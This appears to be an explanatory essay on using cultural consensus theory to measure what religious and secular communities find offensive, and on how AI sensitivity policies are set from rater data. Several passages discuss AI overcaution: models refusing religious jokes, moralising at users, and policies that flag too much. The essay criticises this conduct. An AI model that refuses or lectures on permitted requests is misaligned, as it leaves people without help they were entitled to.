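# Measuring what religious and secular communities find offensive, and setting AI sensitivity policies from the results

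## What a sensitivity policy is and why one average does not serve every community

A sensitivity policy is the set of rules for when an AI model should answer, add context, soften its wording or decline if a reply may offend. Any company that offers a chat model to the public has such a policy, even if it doesn't call it that. People ask these models to write jokes about priests, explain why some Muslims object to pictures of Muhammad, argue that God does not exist, or draft a sermon against same-sex marriage. The company has to decide roughly in advance how the model will respond. Religious and secular people often judge the same reply differently, so a policy that suits one community may seem insulting or too timid to another.

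Companies learn what offends largely by asking people and pooling the answers. Cultural consensus theory (CCT), a family of statistical models that anthropologists have developed since the 1980s, instead uses such answers to estimate what a group holds in common, how well each member knows it, and whether a sample contains one set of shared answers or several. No published study appears to have applied CCT to offence across religious and secular communities, so the argument for using it there relies on its record on other subjects and on separate data about who finds what offensive.

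### How a policy reaches a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, and at that stage it has no policy. The company then adds one using several methods, most of them at the same time.

One way to set out a sensitivity policy is in a written document. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published what it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Principles on their own are hard to apply, so OpenAI adds examples, each with a prompt, a reply that follows the principle and usually one that breaks it. In an example from *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply supplies the plan, and the bad one first makes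 the user consider the ethics of selling tobacco. A company could write a similar pair of replies to a request for a joke about a saint, one that tells the joke and one that lectures the user on respect.

Ratings are a second route, and the one that matters most here. The company pays people, called raters, to label items for a dataset using their own judgement. Each item is usually a prompt together with a model's reply. Raters may mark each item safe or unsafe, or pick the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, engineers train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the main model towards replies that the second model scores highly. In the usual version of this method, they adjust the main model using only a single score for each reply, so any disagreement among the raters is lost.

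Filters separate from the model may also check prompts or replies and block some of them. These filters are commonly trained on labelled items too, so they reflect the same pooled judgements. OpenAI counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers of its product outside the model.

The instructions of the business that deploys the model, which Anthropic calls the operator, come last. A Catholic school might tell its tutoring assistant to avoid crude humour, while a comedy-writing service might ask for it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow restrictive instructions without a stated reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one, such as "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested." Users can adjust the model's behaviour further, as far as the operator allows.

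Operators and users only adjust a default, though, and most people never change the settings. When nobody has given a model special instructions, how it handles a joke about a prophet depends on the written rules and the ratings. The rules also depend on the ratings, because nobody can apply a rule against needless insult without some idea of what insults whom.

### What the laboratories publish

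OpenAI released its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the rewrite is meant to help models "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". OpenAI now organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two changes bear on offence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms and retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

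*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of these rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Weak defaults, such as tone, can shift on a hint from the context, while strong ones, such as truthfulness and objectivity, shift only on an explicit request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

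Suppose a user's earlier chats show that he is an observant Muslim. On a plain reading of these rules, the model may add the customary blessing after the Prophet's name without being asked, since that is a matter of style. It should give him the same account of early Islamic history it gives everyone else, unless he asks for a believer's account.

OpenAI also lets people waive some protections. It explains that a user who asks the model to roast him should generally get the roast, because his request outranks a weaker default against abuse. That works when only the person who asked might be offended. A user who asks for a joke at the expense of Hindus is not waiving a protection of his own, and his consent is little guide to how Hindus would take it.

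Anthropic puts less weight on rules. Askell and colleagues "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and by good values they do not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They accept that this makes Claude less predictable, and they keep firm rules for cases where mistakes would be severe. They want Claude to be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to tighten it, so a user who wants no swearing can ask for that. They also insist that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". A model that declines every joke about religion fails people who have good reason to want one, and a company that assumes refusals do no harm will end up with far too many.

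Neither company claims that its document accurately describes what its models already do. Both also leave room for moral disagreement. OpenAI writes that models often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and it conceded in the previous version of its rules, *Model Spec* (2025), that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". This is sensible, but both following relevant social norms by default and using good judgement require somebody to know what the norms are, and whose norms are relevant when a devout reader and a secular one would want different replies.

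### What pooling hides

The usual way to measure what people find offensive is to pool raters and take an average or a majority vote, but this can hide what offends a smaller group. In an invented example, a company asks 100 raters, 80 secular and 20 devout, whether a joke about a prophet is offensive. Four of the secular raters (5%) and 18 of the devout raters (90%) say yes. Together they are 22% of the pool, so the company labels the joke safe by majority vote.

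The figure of 22% is accurate as a description of the pool. The trouble is that quite different situations produce it:

| Invented item | Offended, of 80 secular raters | Offended, of 20 devout raters | Offended overall | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a prophet | 4 (5%) | 18 (90%) | 22% | safe |
| Crude joke about a politician | 18 (22.5%) | 4 (20%) | 22% | safe |
| Reply that treats unbelief as a moral failing | 22 (27.5%) | 0 (0%) | 22% | safe |

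The joke about the politician offends some people, seemingly regardless of their religion. The joke about the prophet offends nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other. A model trained on the last two columns cannot distinguish the two jokes.

Lowering the threshold would change how many items the company flags, but the company would still be relying on an average that does not show the split between communities. If it flagged anything that offends, say, 20% of raters, it would flag all three items, and its model would become cautious about politicians because of a complaint that no community particularly shares.

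The majority label also depends on which raters the company hires. With 80 devout raters and 20 secular ones, the same joke offends 73% of the pool and is labeled offensive, even though neither community's views have changed. If the share of each community that is offended stays the same, the label flips once devout raters make up about 53% of the pool. Companies also seldom show every item to every rater. If three raters drawn at random from a large workforce with the original mix judge each item, no devout rater will see about half of the items.

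In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that report both their raters' demographics and where the raters come from. They found eight. In one of them, 97% of the raters belonged to a single cultural zone, meaning a cluster of countries with similar survey answers about values. The researchers estimated that labelling without regard to culture would pass as safe roughly 10% of the items in the datasets they examined, even though raters from some cultures would find those items unsafe.

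That estimate is the closest we have to a real-world measure of how large the problem in the invented table is, but it concerns countries. One of the map's two axes runs from traditional to secular values, but the map places whole nations on it, so an atheist in a traditional country gets the same position as a devout neighbour. Measurements that include raters' self-reported religion are more relevant here.

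### Who counts as religious or secular

A religious community here means people who identify with a religious tradition and have enough contact with others in it, through worship, family or schooling, to know what its members tend to find offensive. Sunni Muslims in Bradford and Southern Baptists in Tennessee would both count. A secular community means people who follow no religion, or whose religion has little influence on what they find offensive. This includes convinced atheists and members of humanist societies, as well as the many much less organised people who rarely think about religion.

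Neither religious nor secular communities are uniform. A Catholic who attends a traditional Latin Mass and one who goes to church only at Christmas may react quite differently to the same cartoon. Some secular people dislike mockery of religion because it seems unkind to a minority, while others regard it as a healthy tradition. Many people are both religious and secular in some sense, such as secular Jews who keep the festivals. Secular people may share no view of offence and merely lack the views that some believers share. The two labels are therefore useful for deciding whom to recruit, but a study should not assume that everyone with the same label would give the same answers.

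### A shared answer, and for whom

CCT tests that assumption. The basic idea can be illustrated with a teacher who has lost the answer key to a multiple-choice test but still has the pupils' papers. Pupils who know the material will mostly give the same answers, because each question has one right answer, while the guessers' answers will vary more. By looking at who agrees with whom over many questions, the teacher can work out who probably knows the subject, give those papers more weight, and reconstruct the key.

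Anthropologists apply this reasoning to culture, where no answer key exists in advance. They treat the answers a group shares as the key, and a person's competence is how well they know it. The people who answer are informants, whom the researcher asks about items as members of a community. Raters usually report personal offence, meaning whether an item offends them. Informants can also report a perceived community norm, meaning what they believe most members would find offensive. A churchgoer may laugh at a joke about the Virgin Mary while knowing that most of the parish would not.

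A single-key model assumes one answer key for everybody, and it describes informants well when their agreement follows a single pattern across many items. It probably would not fit the invented pool. If the devout raters consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the secular raters across items, a multi-key model could estimate two answer keys and identify which raters share each one. A single item could never show this, however lopsided its figures, because the evidence is that the same people agree repeatedly. Sometimes the answers form no pattern at all. These informants then have no shared answer for a policy to follow, and an average would hide this because it can be calculated whether or not people agree.

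The company could instead record each rater's religion and report a separate average for each group. That would be enough for the joke about the prophet, and it is much simpler. It works less well when the recorded categories are not the ones that divide people. If the main disagreement were between strict and relaxed believers of every faith, separate averages for Christians, Muslims and Hindus would hide it, because each would combine both kinds of believer. A group average also does not show whether the group has a settled norm that some members know poorly or is simply divided.

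Researchers have begun to use the theory on language models. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, in 10 countries and 12 subject areas, including religious values. They criticize earlier comparisons between models and populations for relying on averages and distributions of answers, which ignore differences within a group. In their study, a high competence score means close agreement with the majority pattern, and they caution that it does not show better cultural knowledge. A reformist rabbi who disagrees with most of the congregation about what is offensive could score low for that reason alone.

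## What existing studies show about religious and secular judgements

Religious and secular people judge offensive material differently, but most studies that show this had another purpose. The large datasets of offence ratings usually record where raters live but not their religious beliefs. Psychologists do ask about religion, but they use smaller samples and tend to ask about jokes or morals rather than a chatbot's replies.

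### Country as a stand-in for religion

Saakyan and colleagues found eight safety datasets among 1,062 candidates. All eight record raters' age and gender, and six record ethnicity. The researchers' comparison of the datasets' contents does not include religion, so country has to serve as a proxy for it. The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones, such as Catholic Europe and the Confucian zone, and tested whether knowing a rater's zone helps predict the ratings.

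The researchers used multilevel models, which here treat each rating as the sum of the overall average, an amount for how harsh the rater tends to be, an amount for how bad the item tends to seem, and a remainder that the model cannot explain. They then added age, gender and (where they had it) ethnicity, followed by the rater's zone, checking each time whether the fit improved by more than chance would allow. In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone improved the fit even with demographics already in the model. The exceptions were DIVE, which holds ratings of AI-generated images, and NLPositionality, where nearly all the raters came from one zone.

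The effect is small, though. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.64% across the eight datasets. The effect also doesn't necessarily mean that zones disagree about which items are worse, because these models shift all of a zone's scores by the same amount on every item. If Brazilians and Swedes ranked the comments identically but Brazilians scored each one half a point higher, the model would find an effect of zone, even though the two groups shared one answer key and differed only in response bias, or how they use the scale.

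*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes D3, the dataset with the most ratings. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 4,554 social-media comments on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The raters also filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns, but the dataset does not include their religion.

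The regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group, including Christians, Jews and Muslims, but individual comments did not consistently divide the more religious regions from the less religious ones. For example, one commenter asks whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions labelled this offensive on balance. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa, one of the most religious parts of the world, did not, and neither did those in Western Europe, Oceania or the region around China.

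People in the same region did not agree much with each other either. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and about 0.10 across them. This is partly because the team chose half of the comments for having divided earlier raters. Even so, agreement this weak gives little reason to treat a world region as a community with a single standard for what is offensive.

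Moral values may predict ratings better than demographics do, and Saakyan and colleagues cite the same team's *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) as evidence for this. In D3, though, grouping raters into six clusters by their answers to the moral questionnaire gave mixed results, with agreement within clusters ranging from 0.07 to 0.18. The questionnaire also covers purity, the avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination, which is about the closest thing in these data to a measure of religion.

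### Comments that offend only one part of the world

A small average effect could still hide a few items that matter a great deal to one culture. To look for them, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants, using the traditional-to-secular axis and the survival-to-self-expression axis. Survival values stress economic and physical security, and self-expression values include tolerance of minorities and a wish to take part in decisions. They gave each item a score for each quadrant.

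1. Count the quadrant's ratings of the item, and how many of them call it unsafe. On scales with several steps, anything above the lowest step generally counts as unsafe, so "slightly offensive" is enough.
2. Leave the quadrant out if it has fewer than three ratings, or if all its raters are of the same gender or age group (or, in some datasets, ethnicity).
3. Estimate the probability that a majority of people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. Before seeing any votes, the method treats every possible share of people, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Three votes out of three therefore give a probability of 94% rather than certainty.
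4. Multiply that probability by the probability, in each of the other quadrants, that a majority would *not* call the item unsafe.

If the result is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, the item counts as culturally sensitive.

One D3 comment expresses disgust with the Roman Catholic Church and asks how many more decades it will take "to wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries called it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. These ratings imply a 98.4% probability that a majority of the traditional group finds it offensive and a 99.8% probability that a majority of the secular group does not. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.98. Any ratings from the other two quadrants would lower the score somewhat.

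By this method, 485 (10.9%) of the 4,453 D3 comments with enough ratings are culturally sensitive. The share is between 11% and 14% in four of the other datasets and 3% in the remaining one. One of those four had only nine usable items. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average share from about 10% to about 3%, and raising it to 0.9 cuts it to 0.4%.

Much of that fall could be due to the small number of raters. If each quadrant has three raters, and all three in one quadrant object while nobody in the other three quadrants does, the score is still only 0.77. An item with so few ratings can never pass a threshold of 0.8, however sharply it divides people. At a threshold of 0.5, by contrast, items can pass too easily. When only two quadrants are compared, an item passes if two of three raters object in one and none of three object in the other, and among thousands of comments some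 will split that way by chance. Saakyan and colleagues call their figures a rough estimate, which seems right.

The score is also a poor measure of religious disagreement. It counts a comment only if exactly one quadrant objects, so it would miss a comment that offended both traditional quadrants and neither secular one, which is the pattern a divide between religious and secular countries would produce. Response bias may also affect the score. The traditional, survival quadrant is the sole objector to 289 of the 485 comments, but its raters objected to about 60% of D3 comments in general, against 48% for the secular, self-expression quadrant. Some of the 289 are probably borderline comments that counted as offensive only because this quadrant's raters object more readily.

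Country is also at best a proxy for religion, and it can be a bad one. The raters in DICES-990, a dataset of chatbot conversations, come only from the United States and India, so sorting them by country counts any Southern Baptists among them as secular and any atheists in Delhi as traditional.

Both teams are wary of turning such results into policy. Davani and colleagues write that even if one group takes offence more readily, moderation should not necessarily differ for that group. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with whoever calls an item unsafe could make models refuse too much.

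### Affiliation: jokes, thoughts and morals

Studies that ask people their religion find larger differences. Ott and Schweizer (2018), in *Does religion shape people’s sense of humour?*, showed 24 jokes and cartoons, 18 of them about religion, to people recruited online. Most were under 40 and lived in the United States. They rated how funny each joke was and chose between "This is offensive to me" and "This is not offensive to me". Removing unreliable responses left 783 people, including 57 Muslims and 52 Hindus. The table gives the percentage of each group who found a joke offensive, excluding anyone who did not understand it.

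| Joke | Christians | Muslims | Hindus | Agnostics | Atheists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 | 18% | 24% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Cartoon about the Trinity | 56% | 36% | 27% | 17% | 9% |
| Joke about the Koran | 12% | 49% | 24% | 10% | 3% |
| Joke about the Holocaust | 35% | 24% | 13% | 21% | 14% |
| Non-religious joke about a deer | 10% | 12% | 36% | 1% | 1% |

Believers took offence four or five times as often as atheists and agnostics, but religious groups differed in which jokes offended them. The joke about the Koran offended hardly more Christians than agnostics. Of the three most offensive jokes about each religion, 44% of Christians objected to those about Christianity and 15% to those about Islam. Among Muslims, 47% objected to those about Islam and 28% to those about Christianity. A policy that treated "religious users" as one audience would misjudge what offends many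 of these people.

The numbers for Hindus are harder to interpret. Nearly all of them (97%) lived in India, so their dislike of the deer joke could reflect their religion or their country. The Muslim responses are more informative because about half came from India and half from the United States, and the two groups answered almost identically. That suggests religious affiliation mattered more than country, though with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a fair-sized difference. The study also excluded 16 responses in which people had marked more than half of the jokes offensive, which removes careless answers but may also remove the strictest believers.

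People who found a joke offensive did not always dislike it. Hindus rated more than two thirds of the jokes that offended them as okay or better, and chose "not funny" for only about a fifth. This gives companies a reason not to treat every "offensive" vote as a vote for refusal.

The best evidence for separating the effects of religious affiliation and country is about moral judgement rather than offence. In 2001 the psychologists Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin reported that American Protestants condemned people for immoral thoughts more than American Jews did. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, repeated one of the 2001 experiments with 833 people in five countries, after publicly committing to their methods. Participants read about Mr. B., a married man who sometimes deliberately imagines having an affair with a colleague. They gave their impression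 of him and said how far they agreed that immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions.

| Group | Country | People | Impression of Mr. B. (higher is kinder) | "Thoughts are as bad as actions" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | United States | 94 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Jewish | Israel | 106 | 0.26 | 2.63 |
| Nonreligious | United States | 68 | 0.26 | 1.90 |
| Nonreligious | China | 138 | −0.18 | 2.75 |
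| Catholic | United States | 87 | −0.09 | 2.62 |
| Catholic | Ireland | 89 | 0.28 | 2.55 |
| Protestant | United States | 91 | −0.16 | 3.16 |
| Protestant | Brazil | 160 | −0.33 | 4.07 |

The original finding held. Before any adjustment, American Jews and Protestants differed by 0.66 standard deviations, close to the 0.71 of the first study. Nonreligious Americans and nonreligious Chinese also differed by 0.66, so the gap by country was as large as the gap by religion.

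After the researchers controlled for sex, education and religiosity, the differences between countries in impressions of Mr. B. disappeared for everyone except Catholics, but the differences in the belief about thoughts and actions remained. The questions making up the impression score also did not relate to each other in the same way in every group, so Wormley and colleagues caution that comparing the averages may mislead. Religion and country both seem to matter, but the exact sizes of the differences may not be reliable.

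In *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021) studied which rules people regard as moral rather than matters of custom, manners or law. This matters for offence because people react more strongly to breaches of moral rules. In one experiment, Americans expected to feel more anger and disgust when someone broke a rule that an earlier sample had treated as moral.

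For the main study, two members from each of the Jewish, Mormon, Muslim and Hindu communities listed rules that their community follows. The researchers picked ten rules from each religion, added ten others, and gave all 50 rules to about 50 people from each religion and 50 secular people. Participants said whether they agreed with each rule and whether that judgement was a moral one. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group rules that received similar answers.

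Secular participants treated eight rules as moral, all concerning harm, justice or rights. Jewish participants treated only the same eight as moral. They saw most of the Jewish rules as belonging together, but not as moral. Mormon participants treated the eight as moral along with seven of their own ten religious rules. Muslim participants included seven of the eight and nine of their own ten. Hindu participants showed no clear division, which might be because Hinduism is diverse or because only 36% of them were native English speakers. The main results were the same in a second sample.

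In both of these studies, American Jews' judgements are much closer to those of secular Americans than to those of Protestants, Mormons or Muslims. Sorting raters into "religious" and "secular" would put American Jews in the religious group, which is the wrong one for these questions. They might well belong in that group for other subjects, such as jokes about the Holocaust or the Sabbath, so the right grouping seems to depend on the subject.

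### How devout people are

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, and asked about their beliefs, experiences and demographics. People with even a mild religious leaning were more likely to give a comment a higher toxicity score, according to a summary of the results in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025).

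The later paper also measures how closely each group's scores rise and fall with a comment's severity, as judged by all the raters together. Groups of raters for whom religion was important followed the overall judgement less closely than others did. These raters may have used the scale less carefully or less consistently. Or they may have been consistent but had different views about which comments were worst, in which case the overall judgement is the wrong standard for them. Checking whether they agree with each other would distinguish these explanations. The paper's measure does not do this, but CCT is designed to.

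Ott and Schweizer did not use a scale of devoutness, but participants could describe themselves as non-practising members of a faith. These people found 11% of the jokes offensive, roughly midway between believers and sceptics. They were closer to Christians on the Trinity cartoon, which offended 38% of them and 56% of Christians. The category combines non-practising members of every religion, so it can't be used to compare non-practising Catholics with devout ones.

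Wormley and colleagues measured religiosity with two questionnaires. When they compared only American Jews and Protestants, the gap remained after adjusting for religiosity, sex and education, so the Protestants' greater devoutness does not seem to fully explain it. When they compared all four American groups at once, only the gap between Jews and Catholics remained. It is not very surprising that the gap between Protestants and the nonreligious did not remain, because the study defined nonreligious people partly by their lack of belief in God, and adjusting for religiosity removes much of what distinguishes them from Protestants.

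Some evidence suggests that devoutness makes people readier to take offence, and some suggests that religious affiliation matters separately. But few studies of offence have included both with enough people to tell their effects apart. Separating them would require observant and lapsed members of the same faith, in more than one country, to rate the same items.

### What offends secular people

In Ott and Schweizer's joke study, atheists marked jokes as "offensive" in only 4% of their votes, but none of the 24 jokes was aimed at atheists. The religious jokes targeted Christians, Muslims and Jews. A fair comparison between atheists and the Muslims who objected to the joke about the Koran would need jokes about atheists being empty, arrogant or bound for hell.

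Atheists and agnostics objected mostly to mockery of other people. The Holocaust joke offended them most. Among atheists, a cartoon about Muslim tolerance came second, at 11%, ahead of anything about Christianity. Even so, Christians were more than twice as likely as atheists to find the Holocaust joke offensive. Secular people took offence at these jokes less often overall than Christians did, and the two groups differed in which jokes they ranked as worst.

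Larger datasets contain many items that only secular countries object to. For 138 of the 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3, the only quadrant that objected was one of the two secular ones. The same was true of 125 of 174 in CREHate, a hate speech dataset, although it has no usable ratings from traditional, survival countries. Saakyan and colleagues cite a CREHate comment that congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality, which the commenter links to grooming. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, but only one of five from secular, survival countries did. Secularity cannot explain this difference, because both groups live in secular countries. A more likely explanation is tolerance of minorities, which belongs to the self-expression axis.

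Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern among individuals. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. A secular person may belong to any of these groups and take offence for that reason rather than because of unbelief.

These findings make it doubtful that secular people form one community where offence is concerned. Nonreligious Americans and nonreligious Chinese differed over Mr. B. as much as American Jews and Protestants did. Wormley and colleagues suggest that many Chinese people who claim no religion still keep folk practices such as ancestor worship, and that Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist teachings about the mind remain influential. The answer "no religion" may therefore describe quite different people in China and the United States.

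### Whether members of a group agree

Nearly all of these results are group averages, and the same average can have different explanations. Muslims found the three harshest jokes about Islam offensive 47% of the time. They may be divided about such jokes, or nearly all of them may know that most Muslims would object, while about half don't mind personally. Ott and Schweizer asked only about personal offence, so their data cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters considerably for a company deciding how its model should joke about Islam with a stranger.

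Testing whether a community shares an answer requires many of its members to judge the same items. PRISM, a dataset of chatbot feedback from about 1,300 raters, cannot be used for this because each person scored only their own conversations. D3 has many people judging the same items, but it lacks the religious groups needed for the test. The joke study meets both requirements, but it included only about 50 Muslims and 50 Hindus, and the researchers chose the jokes themselves.

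Levine and colleagues came closest to the method CCT researchers would use, since they had members of each religion supply the rules. But they grouped the rules rather than the people, so they did not estimate whether some Mormons knew the Mormon pattern better or shared it more fully than others. Anthropologists have applied CCT to religious groups, including two congregations in Brazil, but not to what those groups find offensive.

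## Writing the questions: personal offence, community norms and what a model should do

Suppose a model tells a joke in which a rabbi haggles with God over the Sabbath, and the company wants to know whether the joke went too far. It could ask a member of a synagogue whether the joke offends her, whether most people in her synagogue would find it offensive, or whether an AI assistant should tell it. Surveys often combine these questions, but her answers might differ. She might like the joke herself, know that most of her congregation would find it offensive, and think an assistant should tell such a joke to anyone who asks for one.

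Suppose researchers ask a synagogue member whether a joke offends her, whether it violates her community's norms, and whether an AI assistant should tell it. Her first answer describes her own reaction. Her second is a belief about other people, so it can be mistaken. Her third is a judgement about policy, and that policy also affects people outside the synagogue.

Some of the best evidence of how far these answers diverge comes from American politics. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. They said whether it offended them, how offensive they thought people of other political affiliations would find it, and whether social media should allow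 it. Of the general political comments that each group marked as offensive, Democrats and Republicans wanted to remove 23%, and independents 17%. A policy of removing everything that offended a group would therefore have removed more than four times as much as the group wanted. These percentages may not apply to chatbots, because people may hold a company's assistant to a stricter standard than a stranger on YouTube.

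### Why CCT suits the question about the community

Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out the theory in their 1986 paper, *Culture as Consensus*. They assume that informants share one set of answers and differ in how much of it they know. This is a reasonable way to think about a community norm. A new member of a mosque may not yet know which jokes the others dislike, but someone who has attended for 30 years probably does.

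Cultural consensus analysis is a poor way to think about personal offence. A man who enjoys a joke that the rest of his congregation hates is not mistaken. Romney and colleagues exclude such answers, writing that "preference" data, where each person may have an idiosyncratic view, need other kinds of models. A researcher can still run the calculation on personal answers, but the competence scores then show only how typical each person is.

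Rewording can turn a question about feelings into one about shared beliefs. Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, asked 150 Americans and others recruited online to judge 53 statements, all beginning "Most people feel loved when". Nearly everyone who gave a definite answer agreed about pets being happy to see their owners. They split 51% to 49% on attending a religious ceremony. One possible reason is that a churchgoer and an atheist pictured different people when they read "most people".

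In the closest precedent for a study of offence, the questions specify whose reactions to judge. Boiger, De Deyne and Mesquita (2013), in *Emotions in "the world"*, asked Belgian students how likely various situations were to make "most students you know" angry or ashamed, and compared the answers with earlier ones from American students. They chose this wording partly because people have less reason to flatter themselves when reporting on others. The eigenvalue ratio, which measures agreement among respondents, was 3.0 in the United States and 6.5 in Belgium for anger, and 3.5 and 3.6 for shame, so all four ratios met the customary threshold of 3 to 1. The ratings also covered how often each situation occurs, so the students may have agreed partly about frequency rather than anger.

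A question about community norms has to specify whose norms it means. In *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) call the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone's choices that person's "reference network". For a father deciding when his daughter should marry, this might include neighbours, religious leaders and relatives in distant villages. A Catholic informant could answer for "most people in your parish". Many secular people belong to no such organisation, so "most of your friends and family who are not religious" would probably work better for them than "the secular community".

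The word "offensive" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a reply upsets people or that they think it wrongs them. An argument against the existence of God may sadden a believer who sees nothing improper in it. If a company cares about insult, it should ask respondents whether most people would feel insulted.

A workable set of questions about each item might be:

- **Personal offence:** How offensive do you find this reply?
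- **Community norm:** How offensive would most people in your parish find it?
- **Prediction:** Out of 10 people in your parish, how many would find it offensive?
- **Preferred response:** Should an assistant give this reply, add context, soften it or decline?

Asking four questions about each of thirty items would require 120 answers from each informant, which is a lot. CCT requires the same informants to answer the community question about many items, so that question should have priority. Random subsets of informants could answer the others, since calculating an ordinary percentage doesn't require every informant to judge every item.

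### When a community misjudges itself

CCT estimates what informants believe about their community, and a belief they all share may still be false. In the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues, Democrats and independents agreed closely about what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted Republicans' answers well. A researcher who looked only at the agreement would have trusted these predictions.

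Like outsiders, members of a community can misjudge what other members think. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately reject a norm while believing that most others support it. Bicchieri and colleagues distinguish a personal normative belief (what I think people should do) from a normative expectation (what I think others believe people should do). Mistaken expectations alone can sustain a practice. For instance, parents may marry off their daughters young because they overestimate how much their neighbours care about chastity. Members of a church could likewise avoid a joke that hardly any of them mind.

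Such errors can be large. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study of 11 countries, found that people underestimated how many others held pro-climate views by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. People also often describe themselves as more open towards other social groups than those around them, a pattern that *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* calls conservative bias. If this bias extends to religious offence, informants will describe their communities as stricter than they are.

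However, the direction of the gap varies too much for a standard correction. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compared about 4,600 people's attitudes to five workplace norms with their estimates of what most employees thought. Participants rated the majority's attitude higher than their own for four norms, by up to 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and lower for the fifth, by 0.55 points.

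*The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, points out that detecting pluralistic ignorance requires comparing people's private views with the views they attribute to others. The question set therefore includes a prediction. Its wording follows *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia*, which asked villagers how many people out of 10 in their village thought that people should use a latrine. In an invented example, a joke about fasting offends three in 10 members of a mosque, but members guess on average that it would offend seven in 10. Nearly all of them say that most members would object. CCT would correctly show that they share this belief, but only their personal answers would show that it is false.

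However, the personal answers may not be honest. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that people subject to pluralistic ignorance hide their real views because they expect disapproval, so a robot that learned from their stated preferences would follow norms many of them would like to abandon. Anonymous answers would help, and informants should not fill in the survey beside other members. Even then, some will probably claim offence they don't feel, which would make the measured gap too small.

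Small gaps on one-sided items also mean little. If a reply offends only 2% of a community, almost any wrong guess at that figure will be too high, so careless guessing can produce a gap that looks like pluralistic ignorance.

People's predictions also depend on their own views. In the false consensus effect, people who hold a view think it is more common than people who reject it do. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* cites a meta-analysis of 155 tests that found the effect reliable and moderate in size. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing predicted that 61% of other students would be, and those who refused predicted 30%. This can be rational, because your own opinion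 is some evidence of what people like you think. But it could make a community with one norm appear to have two, because its more easily offended members describe it as more easily offended. Comparing each informant's personal and community answers would help show whether this has happened.

McCoy and Prelec instead use people's predictions of others' answers to find cases where the majority is wrong. Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg often expect others to get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than people predict, even if it loses. The simple rule is to choose whichever answer is more popular than predicted. The researchers built a fuller statistical model on this idea and tested it on 490 questions about state capitals, art prices, skin lesions and trivia. The model made 27% fewer errors than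 majority voting, and the simple rule did about as well as the model.

Applying the rule to offence would mean asking informants whether most of their parish would object to a joke about the Pope, and what share of informants they expect to say yes. If 65% say yes but the average prediction is 85%, the rule selects "no". That would be right if the dissenters had seen the joke well received at parish suppers, but wrong if they merely had unusual friends. Anonymous personal answers are a more direct check, so the rule seems most useful where people won't give those honestly.

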